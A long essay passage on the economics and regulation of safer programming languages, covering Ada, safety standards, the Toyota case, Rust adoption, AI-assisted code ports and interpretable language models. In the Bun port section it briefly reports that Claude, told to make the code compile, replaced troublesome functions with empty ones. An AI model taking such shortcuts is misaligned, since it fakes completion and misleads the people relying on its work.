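Paige went further than the committee had advised. In *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, a memo of 29 April 1997, Paige (1997) ended the Ada requirement for all software, including weapons software, and told projects that they no longer needed waivers. An e-mail under his name from that February, which Harbaugh posted but could not vouch for, called the mandate the "lone contentious point of resentment" and promised to support the $15 million. Writing from Paige's office, Brown (1997) confirmed in *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo* that the change took effect when Paige signed the memo. The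 following year, Route Fifty's *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office* (1998) reported that the department was closing the office, which had promoted Ada since 1980 and had a budget of about $4 million.

The Ada law was an act of Congress, so a memo could not repeal it. In July 1996 an Air Force lawyer had advised that a 1992 act made the law permanent, according to the text posted in *AFMC Position on Ada Law* (Garlington, 1996). Other lawyers apparently disagreed, as Garlington had noted a few months earlier in *Ada policy enforcement* (1996). The law's status mattered little in practice, because the law applied only where Ada was cost-effective and the department could stop asking projects to prove that it wasn't.

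Some suppliers had expected the end of the mandate to help Ada. Keller, a defence-industry journalist, quotes a vice president of the Ada vendor Rational Software who thought it could reduce engineers' hostility to the language. In the discussion that Harbaugh had started, Dave Wood, a product manager at another Ada vendor, proposed giving contractors who offered Ada a 20% advantage in bidding. Larry Kilgallen suggested letting contractors choose their own language but making them pay for maintenance and for damage caused by errors. Ken Garlington, who worked for Lockheed Martin, replied that nobody had worked out how to do this. The department certified software as correct when it accepted delivery, and it often gave the maintenance to somebody else.

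### What the safety standards require

Safety standards mostly let developers choose the programming language but require them to select suitable restrictions and justify the choice. The requirements increase with the possible harm. IEC 61508 covers industrial equipment such as emergency shutdown systems and ranks safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), adapts it for road vehicles, with levels from ASIL A to ASIL D that depend on how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could control it. DO-178C, for aircraft, runs from Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to Level A, where it could cause a crash.

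| Standard | Position on language subsets |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Highly recommended at SIL 3 and SIL 4, with no recommendation at SIL 1 and SIL 2 |
| ISO 26262 | Highly recommended at all four levels |
| DO-178C | At Levels A, B and C, code must follow a written coding standard, which identifies the language and any subset |

"Highly recommended" is weaker than "required", but under IEC 61508 a team that omits a highly recommended technique should record its reasons and agree them with the assessor. ISO 26262 lists language subsets as one entry in a table of alternatives, which LDRA reproduces from the 2011 edition. The developer has to choose a suitable combination from the table, or use something else, and explain why the result is adequate. A carmaker could in principle comply without a subset, though one that writes in C would find that hard to justify.

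Some parts of IEC 61508 are firm requirements. *C/C++ Coding Standard Recommendations for IEC 61508* (Medoff and Grebe, 2011), written for the safety consultancy exida, sets out the relevant clauses. Developers must use a coding standard, and it must "proscribe unsafe language features", such as undefined behaviour. If the language does not meet the criteria, the developer must explain why it is still fit for use and what measures make up for its weaknesses.

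IEC 61508 also recommends, at every level, strongly typed languages, which let the compiler catch more mistakes. Ebert noted this in an Ada discussion group in 2003, adding that the standard names Ada, Pascal and Modula-2 as typical examples. Yet firms can still use C for the most dangerous equipment. An advisory annex recommends against plain C at SIL 3 and SIL 4, but highly recommends C at all levels if the team uses a subset of the language, a coding standard and static analysis. A firm with a large stock of C code therefore has good reason to adopt something like MISRA C and little reason to change language. IEC (2025) takes a similar approach to object-oriented languages, listing their risky features and ways to reduce the risk.

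The standards differ in who checks compliance. Aviation regulators must approve the software as part of approving the aircraft, and a manufacturer can't sell the aircraft without their approval. DO-178C is formally only one acceptable way to satisfy them, but almost everyone uses it. IEC 61508 calls for assessors to be more independent at higher safety levels, and for an outside organisation at SIL 4. Under ISO 26262, the assessor of a car's software at ASIL D must be independent of the department that produced it but may work for the same company. Compliance is also voluntary. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety standard requires them to follow ISO 26262, so the pressure to do so comes mainly from contracts between carmakers and suppliers and from the fear of lawsuits.

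A firm can satisfy these standards on paper by writing undemanding coding rules and following them. An experienced assessor should object, but assessors often depend on the firm they are assessing. In American aviation, the regulator delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over a criminal charge that its employees had misled the regulator about the 737 MAX's flight-control software. That software was involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. It did what its specification required, so stricter coding rules would not have prevented the crashes.

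Certification has nevertheless changed how suppliers write software. It required Lockheed to do expensive testing, which SPARK then made cheaper on the C-130J. Boeing responded with its own mandate. The National Research Council recounts that Boeing consulted key suppliers and in 1985 chose Ada as the preferred language for its airliners. It then spent several years evaluating compilers with them and wrote guidelines for a safety-critical subset. Ada made up 70% of the newly developed code on the 777.

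Unlike the Defense Department, Boeing was buying one kind of software, which it understood well, and it prepared its suppliers before relying on them. Even with these advantages, the suppliers' results were mixed. Knowledgeable teams with mature tools became modestly more productive, while others struggled with the language and its compilers. Boeing found no correlation between the language a system was written in and the number of problems it had.

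### Toyota's code in court

In September 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry sped out of control in Oklahoma. The crash injured the driver, Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. At the trial in October 2013, the plaintiffs argued that a software fault had held the throttle open. Their witnesses included Michael Barr, an embedded-software engineer whose team had studied Toyota's source code under tight security.

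Barr testified that only 11 of Toyota's own coding rules matched rules in MISRA C and that the code broke five of those 11. His team checked the program against the 2004 edition of MISRA C and found more than 80,000 violations.

Toyota had calculated that the program would use at most 41% of the stack. Barr put the figure at 94%, partly because he counted calls made through pointers, which Toyota had missed. The code also used recursion, which his figure did not include, so the true maximum could have been higher. An overflow could have overwritten data that the operating system used to schedule its tasks, and Barr argued that the loss of one particular task could leave the throttle open. Bans on recursion and on calls through pointers are meant to remove these dangers.

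Barr could not show that this had happened in Bookout's car, since memory corruption often leaves no trace. NASA engineers working for the American road-safety regulator reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic cause of unintended acceleration in Toyotas. Toyota denied that its software was defective.

The jury found Toyota liable, awarded $3 million in compensation and decided that the company had acted with "reckless disregard". Toyota settled before the jury could set punitive damages, and soon began negotiating settlements in hundreds of similar cases. Because the case was settled, no appeal court ruled on whether breaking coding rules is evidence of a defect.

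It is hard to know how much the coding rules influenced the jury. The studies of NXP's television software found that most violations are unconnected to any fault, so the figure of 80,000 violations is weaker evidence than it sounds. The recursion and the mistaken stack calculation were much better evidence, because they showed that Toyota did not know whether its program could run out of stack.

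A lawsuit subjects software to severe scrutiny. The plaintiffs' experts read Toyota's code and had every reason to look for faults, so a certificate or a well-written policy would have given the company little protection. But this scrutiny comes only after someone has been hurt, and only if the victim can afford a long technical investigation. The compensation was also not large for a company of Toyota's size. Toyota paid far more, $1.2 billion, in a 2014 settlement with American prosecutors that was unrelated to software and concerned misleading statements about floor mats and sticking pedals.

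The verdict may have made other carmakers more careful, but its effect is hard to separate from that of ISO 26262, which first appeared in 2011.

### Guidance on memory safety

The American government has mostly relied on persuasion to promote memory-safe languages. The NSA and CISA have recommended adopting them, and in October 2024 CISA and the FBI published a list of bad practices. They called it dangerous to start a new product line for critical infrastructure in a language such as C or C++ when a memory-safe alternative is readily available. They also asked companies with existing products in such languages to publish a "memory safety roadmap" by 1 January 2026, explaining how they would remove memory-safety bugs from their most important code, such as code that receives data from a network.

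The list was voluntary, so companies that missed the deadline faced no legal penalty, and nobody has to check the roadmaps. Publishing a roadmap exposes a company to embarrassment if it makes no progress, but a company can easily write one too vague to break. Google's Android team had adopted Rust before the NSA or CISA issued this advice, so the guidance can't have caused the clearest example of a company changing course.

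The government could put more pressure on suppliers by refusing to buy products without a credible plan. It would then need staff who could judge whether a plan is credible, and the need for such staff was a large part of the trouble with Ada.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. It exempts cars, certified aviation products and medical devices, which have their own rules. The Act became law in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

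From then on, manufacturers must design products to suit the risks, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and normally provide security updates for at least five years. The act does not require a memory-safe language or a restricted subset, so a company may keep writing in C if it can meet these requirements.

Manufacturers will assess most products themselves, and only some higher-risk categories, such as firewalls, need an outside assessor. National authorities can demand the technical documentation and order a product off the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A dishonest company could exaggerate how carefully it assessed its product, but concealing an attack is riskier because customers or security researchers may discover it.

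It is too early to say whether the act will change how companies write software. It is most likely to do so by changing who pays for repairs. Five years of compulsory updates move some of the cost of bugs from customers to the firm that wrote the software. If most of a firm's urgent updates fix memory errors, writing new components in Rust becomes cheaper by comparison.

A separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, makes it easier for injured people to sue. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, they can presume that its product was defective. They can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely. Bookout's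 lawyers had to persuade a jury without being able to identify the exact fault. In a similar European case, the manufacturer might have to show that its software was sound, which would be much easier if it had written code that people and tools could check.

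## Why firms adopt or refuse without a mandate

Google wrote parts of Android in Rust, although no law required it. Many other firms stayed with unrestricted C and C++. Their refusal can make business sense even when a stricter language would prevent a lot of harm, because the firm that pays for the restrictions often can't collect the benefit.

### Buyers who can't judge the code

The economist George Akerlof (1970) showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* how good products can vanish from a market where only the sellers know which ones are good. His example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. The security researcher Ross Anderson (2001) applied the argument to software in *Why Information Security is Hard*.

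Suppose half the home routers on sale run carefully written software and cost $65 to make, while the other half run careless software and cost $50. Buyers would pay $70 for a careful router and $52 for a careless one, but they can't tell which is which, so they offer the average, $61. The makers of careful routers lose $4 on every sale and leave the market. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to $52. The market ends up with only careless routers, even though a careful one was worth $5 more to its buyer than it cost to make and a careless one only $2 more. This result doesn't depend much on the prices, which I invented.

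A router maker could advertise that it writes its software in Rust, but few buyers know what that means, and competitors can advertise "advanced security" without improving their software. Certification should help, but Anderson pointed out that a seller who chooses and pays the evaluator has a reason to pick a lenient one.

Some buyers wouldn't pay for safer code even if they could recognize it, because the harm falls on somebody else. An attacker who takes over a home router may use it to flood a stranger's website with traffic, and the router's owner may never notice. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's example that people might spend $100 to protect their own computers from viruses but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those computers from attacking a large company.

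Free software libraries have a similar problem. Thousands of firms may depend on one library, and each would rather another firm paid to make it safer. The Trifecta Tech Foundation, a non-profit that rewrites such libraries in Rust, gets €40,000 a year from Google. Jonkers (2026), in *Trifecta Tech Foundation welcomes Google as Gold Sponsor*, calls this a significant contribution and says that maintenance of critical software is "notoriously difficult to fund". Yet €40,000 would not pay one experienced engineer for a year in most rich countries.

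### Worse is better

The Lisp programmer Richard Gabriel gave another explanation for why careful designs lose in *Lisp: Good News, Bad News, How to Win Big* (1991). He compared designers who insist on doing the right thing with designers who put a simple implementation first, even if the result is somewhat less correct. He called the simpler style "worse is better", and his main examples were Unix and C.

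In one of his examples, a program asks the operating system to do something slow, such as read from a disk, and an interruption arrives halfway through. Ideally the system would save its place, deal with the interruption and carry on without the program having to do anything, but that is hard to build. Early Unix instead abandoned the request and returned an error code, so every programmer had to write a loop that tried again. Forgetting the loop caused a bug, but this design kept Unix small.

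Unix and C were small and easy to move to new machines, so they arrived early and ran well on cheap hardware. Gabriel thought that a system with half of what users want could spread this way. Its users would learn to expect less, and once there were enough of them, it would be worth improving until it was nearly the right thing. By the time a better system arrived, users would already have adopted the first one.

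Gabriel's argument fits the record of Ada, whose compilers often reached new processors later than C compilers did. But it is based on a few famous systems, and Gabriel himself had doubts about it, later attacking his own essay under a pseudonym.

C now also has the advantage of a large body of existing code and programmers who know it. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used C program for transferring data over the internet. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far that year, and that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them, or 17%. That is far below the industry's 70% benchmark, so a typical estimate would overstate Rust's benefits for a program like curl. Stenberg doesn't believe in rewriting in any language. He says good architecture, tests and tools let the team change curl with confidence,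 and that C has never made them hold back a feature.

### NVIDIA's move from C to SPARK

The chipmaker NVIDIA had for years used C and C++ for its firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Correcting firmware after sale can be very expensive. AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* describes how NVIDIA's security team was asked for a way to know when code was secure enough to ship. The team suggested that the company stop using C, a proposal its vice president called "fairly heretical".

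In the last quarter of 2018, a small team at NVIDIA tried SPARK on two programs. One is a root of trust, which other security processors rely on to authenticate their code. The other resizes protected regions of memory. The team converted nearly all of the code in three months. NVIDIA's safety assessor then judged SPARK preferable to C and C++ for safety-critical work if developers had enough training. The team concluded that better security and cheaper verification made up for the cost of learning the language.

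The performance result comes from one engineer, Cameron Buschardt, who compared new SPARK modules with equivalent ones in C. The machine instructions were almost identical, and he saw no difference in speed. He had proved that the run-time checks could never fail, so he could leave them out. The account gives no timings.

NVIDIA had five developers trained in SPARK at the end of 2018 and more than 50 by the second quarter of 2022. The company had over 25,000 employees, however, so SPARK remained a specialist's tool. NVIDIA used it mostly for small pieces of code where a mistake would be serious, such as the code that checks whether firmware is genuine. One manager had expected SPARK to double development time, but he found the actual delay "a minor annoyance" as long as teams chose small, well-isolated components. Buschardt called his first attempts to prove anything difficult "disastrous".

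NVIDIA's customers seem to have mattered a great deal. They include makers of cars, robots and medical devices, who employ people to review a supplier's security. Those reviewers can understand a proof, and once they have seen one, they may agree to skip a line-by-line search for bad pointers. Buschardt said this made the product easier to sell. NVIDIA partly escaped the lemons problem because its buyers could recognise better code and had reason to value it.

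The case study is a success story from AdaCore, which sells the SPARK tools. AdaCore's blog post *NVIDIA Security Team* (2022) says that NVIDIA published the study jointly, so invented facts are unlikely, but the selection of facts may still be biased. The study gives no budget and no defect counts from before and after adoption. The growth in trained developers is better evidence than the praise, since NVIDIA had to pay for the training.

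### Rust beside old code in Linux and Windows

The Linux kernel's developers have accepted Rust for new code and left the old C in place. According to Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026), a technology blog's survey, Linux 7.3 has 120,019 lines of Rust out of 31 million, or 0.39%. More than half of those lines are copied from outside libraries. The developers stopped labelling Rust support experimental in Linux 7.0, and the maintainers of some parts of the kernel now accept new drivers only in Rust.

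Two Linux leaders disagree about how much Rust will help. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, says it fixes a few easy bugs but not errors of logic. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, thinks it would have caught about 80% of the kernel's past vulnerabilities. Both could be right. Linux fixes about 13 vulnerabilities a day, most of which Botmonster Tech describes as small mistakes in C, but the bugs that recently made headlines were logic errors.

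Microsoft has moved even more selectively. It has rewritten small parts of Windows in Rust since 2023, including some graphics code, and one examination of a Windows 11 installation found Rust in only six components. In late 2025 Galen Hunt, a Microsoft engineer, announced in a post a goal to eliminate all of the company's C and C++ by 2030. Days later he edited the post to say that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not using AI to rewrite Windows in Rust. Smaller conversions have gone ahead, including that of a text-drawing library with 154,000 lines of C++, which took about six months.

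Even a small addition needs preparation. Google's *Bringing Rust to Pixel Baseband* (2026) describes how engineers added a Rust library to the C and C++ firmware of a phone's modem. The library handles DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Before building it, the engineers wrote tests to check that Rust code could request memory and exchange calls with the existing firmware. They also rejected Rust's usual build tool because linking several Rust components built with it could produce clashing names.

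A firm can reduce its memory-safety vulnerabilities without rewriting its old code. In the slides *Memory Safety at Scale*, Rebert (2026) argues from a study of open-source projects that vulnerabilities have a half-life. Suppose a program has 800 undiscovered vulnerabilities, and people find and fix half of the remaining ones every three years. After nine years, 100 are left, provided that nobody adds more. If programmers write all new code in a safe language, they add very few memory errors, so the total falls. Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell in much this way. The old code is still open to attack during those nine years, so firms have looked for other ways to protect it.

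### Ways to keep C

Google (2024) describes several generations of its own defences. At first the company patched bugs after people found them, which left users exposed until the patch arrived. It then added mitigations, which make a bug harder to exploit. A stack canary, for instance, is a secret value placed next to a function's return address. If an overflow changes the value, the program stops before an attacker can take control. Such mitigations slow the program a little every time it runs.

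Google next tried to find the bugs first, mainly by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for failures. Given the C message copier, it would soon try a length byte larger than the buffer. The overflow might not cause a crash, so testers usually combine fuzzing with a sanitizer, which adds checks to the test version of a program and reports any bad access. Fuzzing works on old code without changing its language, but it finds only the errors that some generated input triggers.

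Sandboxing instead limits the damage an attacker can do. A browser can run its image decoder in a separate process that isn't allowed to open files, so an attacker who takes over the decoder still can't read the user's documents. *Translating C to Rust* (Larson, 2025) discusses the "Rule of Two" that Google's Chromium browser project applies. Code may handle untrusted input, be written in an unsafe language or run with high privileges, but not all three. A team can therefore keep its C decoder and still comply by putting it in a sandbox.

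Sandboxes have bugs too. SecurityWeek reports that Google found a 13-year-old bug that allowed an escape from Chrome's sandbox. An attacker who controlled the process that displays web pages could have made the browser read local files, because the browser didn't properly check some data. A memory-safe language probably wouldn't have prevented this mistake.

Another option is to compile the old C with full memory checks, as the Fil-C compiler does. Rebert quotes estimates that the resulting programs take up to four times as many processor cycles and three to six times as much memory. Google's bounds checks in C++ add 0.30% overhead, but they don't catch a program that uses memory after releasing it. That error is harder to prevent without much overhead unless the code is changed.

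AI has made some of these substitutes much stronger. Google's *Chrome stronger with every update* describes several years of using language models to search for security bugs. An AI agent system the Chrome team built in early 2026 found the 13-year-old flaw. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced CodeMender, an agent that writes patches for vulnerabilities, tests them with fuzzing and static analysis, and sends those that pass to human reviewers. As these tools improve, a firm gives up less by staying with C.

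### What AI does to switching cost

AI also makes it cheaper to move software out of C. According to Larson, in early 2025 OpenAI's o1 could translate only 15% of the 100 C projects in the CRUST-Bench benchmark into working safe Rust, or 37% when allowed to repair its mistakes. By 2026, firms were using AI to port software that people relied on.

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite in Rust of giflib, a C library that reads GIF images. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version was compatible with the original and as fast, but that such translations need continuing human oversight.

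Differential fuzzing feeds the same generated inputs to the old program and the new one and compares the results. Suppose a fuzzer changes a few bytes in a valid GIF. If the C library and its Rust translation return different pictures, the translation may be wrong. But a malformed image that makes the C version overflow its buffer should produce an error in Rust, so somebody has to decide which differences are mistakes.

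The method can also miss a difference that no generated input reveals. Runtime Verification, a company that sells software verification, fuzzed a Rust rewrite of a Linux parser against the original C. It then converted the Rust code into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to prove that the parser handles every possible input safely.

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, is a much larger case. It had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that, like C, leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. The team was spending a lot of time on crashes and memory leaks. Bun reports that one engineer, supervising Anthropic's Claude, ported the code to Rust in 11 days in May 2026:

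1. The engineer spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express common Zig patterns in Rust. Claude then analysed how long each piece of data needed to stay in memory.
2. They tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for reasons why the code was wrong.
4. Claude worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, and then through the failing tests.

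The tests made the port possible. Bun's test suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test either version without changes. On Linux it had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. The port passed the suite on every platform, and nobody skipped or deleted a test. The engineer still had to watch for shortcuts. When he asked Claude to make the code compile, it replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty ones, and he had to change the instructions.

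The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Bun estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the work by hand. At $250,000 each (my assumption), that is $750,000. The delay mattered more than the money, because those engineers could not have fixed bugs or added features in the meantime. Without AI, the team would have kept the old code.

The new version was 2% to 5% faster, partly because the compiler could now optimise across the boundary between Rust and Bun's C++ code. A task that had used 6,745 MB of memory after 2,000 repetitions now used 609 MB. The port also introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has fixed. In one case, Claude had copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code, and a mistake in the port exposed it. Rust's bounds check stopped the program. The Zig version would have written past the end of an array on Mac and Linux,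 where the team compiled it without such checks.

Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model that did the port, so this account deserves the same caution as AdaCore's. However, its figures are more detailed, and outsiders can inspect the code. About 4% of the Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and Bun still depends on large C and C++ libraries, so the port removed only some of the risk.

Other teams have relied on tests in the same way. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026) describes how the browser's developers began their port to Rust with parts of its JavaScript engine, because these were fairly self-contained and an extensive public test suite already covered them. *Anthropic’s Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives* (Smith, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's move of a major service from Python to Rust that producing code is becoming easier than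 proving that it works. A firm with poor tests may therefore still face a high switching cost.

Outsiders who copy somebody else's program also have to keep up with fixes to the original. One AI-assisted copy of curl turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks, and its makers say it cost $8,600, or about five cents per line of C. In that time, Stenberg says, the curl project fixed about 200 bugs that the copy still had. Bun avoided this problem because its own developers adopted the port and stopped working on the Zig version.

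Rewrites can also bring back mistakes that the old program's developers had learned to avoid. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, switched most of its basic commands to Rust versions in 2025 and the last three in 2026. Botmonster Tech reports that an audit of the Rust versions found 113 issues, none of which were memory errors. In one, the command `kill -1` could try to stop every process the user had permission to stop.

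Cheap translation may matter most for libraries that no firm wants to pay for. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes using AI to rewrite widely used, underfunded libraries in Rust. In slides from April 2026, Rebert suggests that AI translation might bring the shift to memory-safe software forward from about 2060 to 2035. Both dates have question marks after them, and the slides include a scenario in which mass rewriting remains infeasible. Bun's port began the following month, which makes that scenario look less likely for software with good tests.

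### What the voluntary adopters had in common

Most firms that accepted restrictions voluntarily already had to deal with the consequences of their bugs. NVIDIA's firmware updates were expensive, and its customers inspected its security. Google has to fix Android's vulnerabilities, and Bun's developers had to fix its crashes. The router maker in the lemons example has no such reason to change.

Adopters also limited the risk of switching. NVIDIA started with two programs and never had to convert everything, because SPARK code can call C. Linux and Windows added Rust one component at a time. Bun converted all its Zig code at once, but it could test the result thoroughly before release and go back to the old version if the port failed. Firms that tried a stricter language and gave up have little reason to publish their experience, so these precautions may be less reliable than the successes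 suggest.

None of these adopters reported a noticeably worse product. NVIDIA's engineer saw no loss of speed, Google's giflib ran as fast as before, and Bun became slightly faster. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to the Rust version of Bun in June 2026, and Bun says that "barely anyone noticed". By contrast, a slowdown of about 5% put off potential users of the Rust video decoder rav1d.

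## Interpretable language models and their measured cost

Researchers have measured the penalty for making language models interpretable in two designs. One design needs at least 100 times the compute of an ordinary model, while the developers of the other report only a small penalty.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict tokens it hasn't been given. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and updates that list in each layer, mostly by multiplying it by weights, which are numbers learned during training. The neurons these weights connect are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things and one concept may involve many neurons. Developers track a model's progress by its loss, which falls as the model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities.

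In their survey, Gao and colleagues sort interpretable designs into five families:

- Functional transparency builds a network from functions that a person can plot, like the curves in the additive model of house prices.
- Concept alignment ties a network's intermediate results to concepts that people recognise.
- Representational decomposability keeps different meanings in separate parts of a network's internal state, for example by giving each word one vector (a list of numbers) for each of its senses.
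- Explicit modularisation divides a network into specialised modules and adds a router that chooses which of them handle each input.
- Latent sparsity induction keeps the usual architecture but pushes most of its connections or activity towards zero.

Researchers have run most of these designs only at small or moderate scale. The field also has no agreed measure of interpretability, so researchers rely on stand-ins such as the number of connections, which don't guarantee that a person can understand the model.

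### Setting most weights to zero

A network is easier to trace when it has fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers with few connections to predict Python code. (This is not the Gao who led the survey.) They started with an ordinary dense network, which uses nearly every weight. After each training step, they kept only the weights furthest from zero in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer over the first half of training, down to about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. This left each neuron with only a few connections, so the network couldn't easily spread a concept across many neurons.

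To see whether this helped, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, it searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the network that can do the task on its own. A pruning program gives every neuron and channel an on/off switch, then adjusts the switches to keep the model accurate with as few parts on as possible. A part that is off outputs its average value over the training text, which carries no information about the current input. A circuit's size is the number of connections left inside it.

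At the same loss, the circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in the dense models. The team also ran the test in reverse and found that switching off only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

One of the circuits closes quotation marks. A Python programmer can open a string with a single or a double quotation mark but must close it with the same kind, so after `print("hello` the model should predict a double one. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in three steps:

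1. In the first layer, one neuron gives a positive signal at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another gives a positive signal at a double mark and a negative one at a single mark.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, a component that copies information from one position in the text to another, uses the first signal to locate the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second signal from there to the end of the text. A positive value favours a double closing mark and a negative value favours a single one.

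A reader can follow this from input to output. The researchers also showed that understanding a circuit can help predict the model's mistakes. A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the complete model did fail on long nested lists. This is good evidence that they had understood the circuit, since a mistaken account would probably not have led them to such a specific fault. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

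But Gao and colleagues at OpenAI studied only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The quotation circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network, so those components may do other work too. Gao and colleagues also concede that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test, in which researchers replace the activity of supposedly irrelevant parts with activity from other inputs instead of a constant average.

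In a July follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started from individual weights instead of tasks. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 short rules to describe those places. For instance, one weight in a model trained on simple stories mattered mostly around verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted".

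They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, which had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance. Restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. A rule also failed if it applied to more than half of the text, because a rule that always applies explains nothing. They repeated the test on ten fresh samples of text and counted only the weights that passed reliably.

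| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable short description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15% |
| Sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Dense story model with the same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, where sparsity raised the share about sixfold. Even so, 85% of the surviving weights in OpenAI's model failed the test. Many of those hardly affect the output, but only about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed. A weight that fails may still have a meaning that no short rule captures. The test also covers only *when* a weight matters, not everything it does.

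### The price of sparsity

According to Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, a comparable sparse one would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

Much of the problem comes from the hardware. AI chips have special circuits for multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second with these circuits and about 60 trillion without them. Scattered zeros don't fit the block format, so a developer must either multiply by the zeros or give up most of the chip's speed. The team expects better training methods to help, but argues that even purpose-built chips could not close the gap, because moving each weight separately takes extra wiring.

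The models are also tiny. The researchers have not been able to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. They propose using them for research instead, perhaps up to the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3.

Another proposal is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. In an early trial, researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. With this approach, developers can keep their ordinary model and use the sparse one to help interpret it after the fact.

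The restriction guarantees only that each neuron has few connections. Anyone can confirm this by counting the nonzero weights, much as a tool can confirm that a C program contains no recursion. Researchers still have to investigate, model by model, whether those connections mean anything to a person.

Networks can also satisfy a restriction while defeating its purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier design called SoLU, in which the strongest neurons in a layer suppressed the others. More neurons came to represent a single concept, as the designers had hoped. But the suppressed neurons still carried a mixture of concepts at low strength, and a later step that rescales signals could amplify them again. Training produced this unintended result because it rewards good predictions, and fitting more concepts into the network improves them.

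### Steerling-8B and its named concepts

A concept bottleneck restricts what information passes through the network without changing the number of connections. A model that identifies animals in photographs, for example, might first score each photograph for stripes, hooves and a mane, and then name the animal from those scores alone. This makes the last step easy to follow, but the model gets worse if the list omits something useful, such as the shape of the ears. Later designs added a side channel for whatever the concepts miss, which improves accuracy but lets part of each answer bypass the concepts.

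Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, has two such side channels. Guide Labs, the company that sells the model, describes it in a release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), and a technical paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

Just before a transformer produces its output, it holds a list of numbers for each position in the text, called the hidden state. Steerling-8B splits it into three parts:

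hidden state = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The known concepts are about 33,000 topics and styles, such as state elections and sarcasm, that Guide Labs' software named before training. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text with these concepts so that Steerling-8B could learn to detect them. The roughly 100,000 discovered concepts emerge during training and have no names. Each concept has its own vector and, at each position in the text, an activation between 0 and 1. For each of the two groups, the model multiplies each vector by its activation and adds up the results. The residual is what remains of the hidden state after subtracting both sums.

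The output layer then gives every token in the vocabulary a score. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight for that token and adds the products. This operation is linear, so the scores of the hidden state's parts add up to the score of the whole. As an invented example, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers and the token "stocks" has the weights (2, 1).

| Part | Its numbers | Contribution to the score for "stocks" |
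|---|---|---|
| Known concept "investing" | 0.5 × (4, 0) = (2, 0) | 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4 |
| Discovered concept 7,041 | 0.2 × (0, 5) = (0, 1) | 0 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Residual | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
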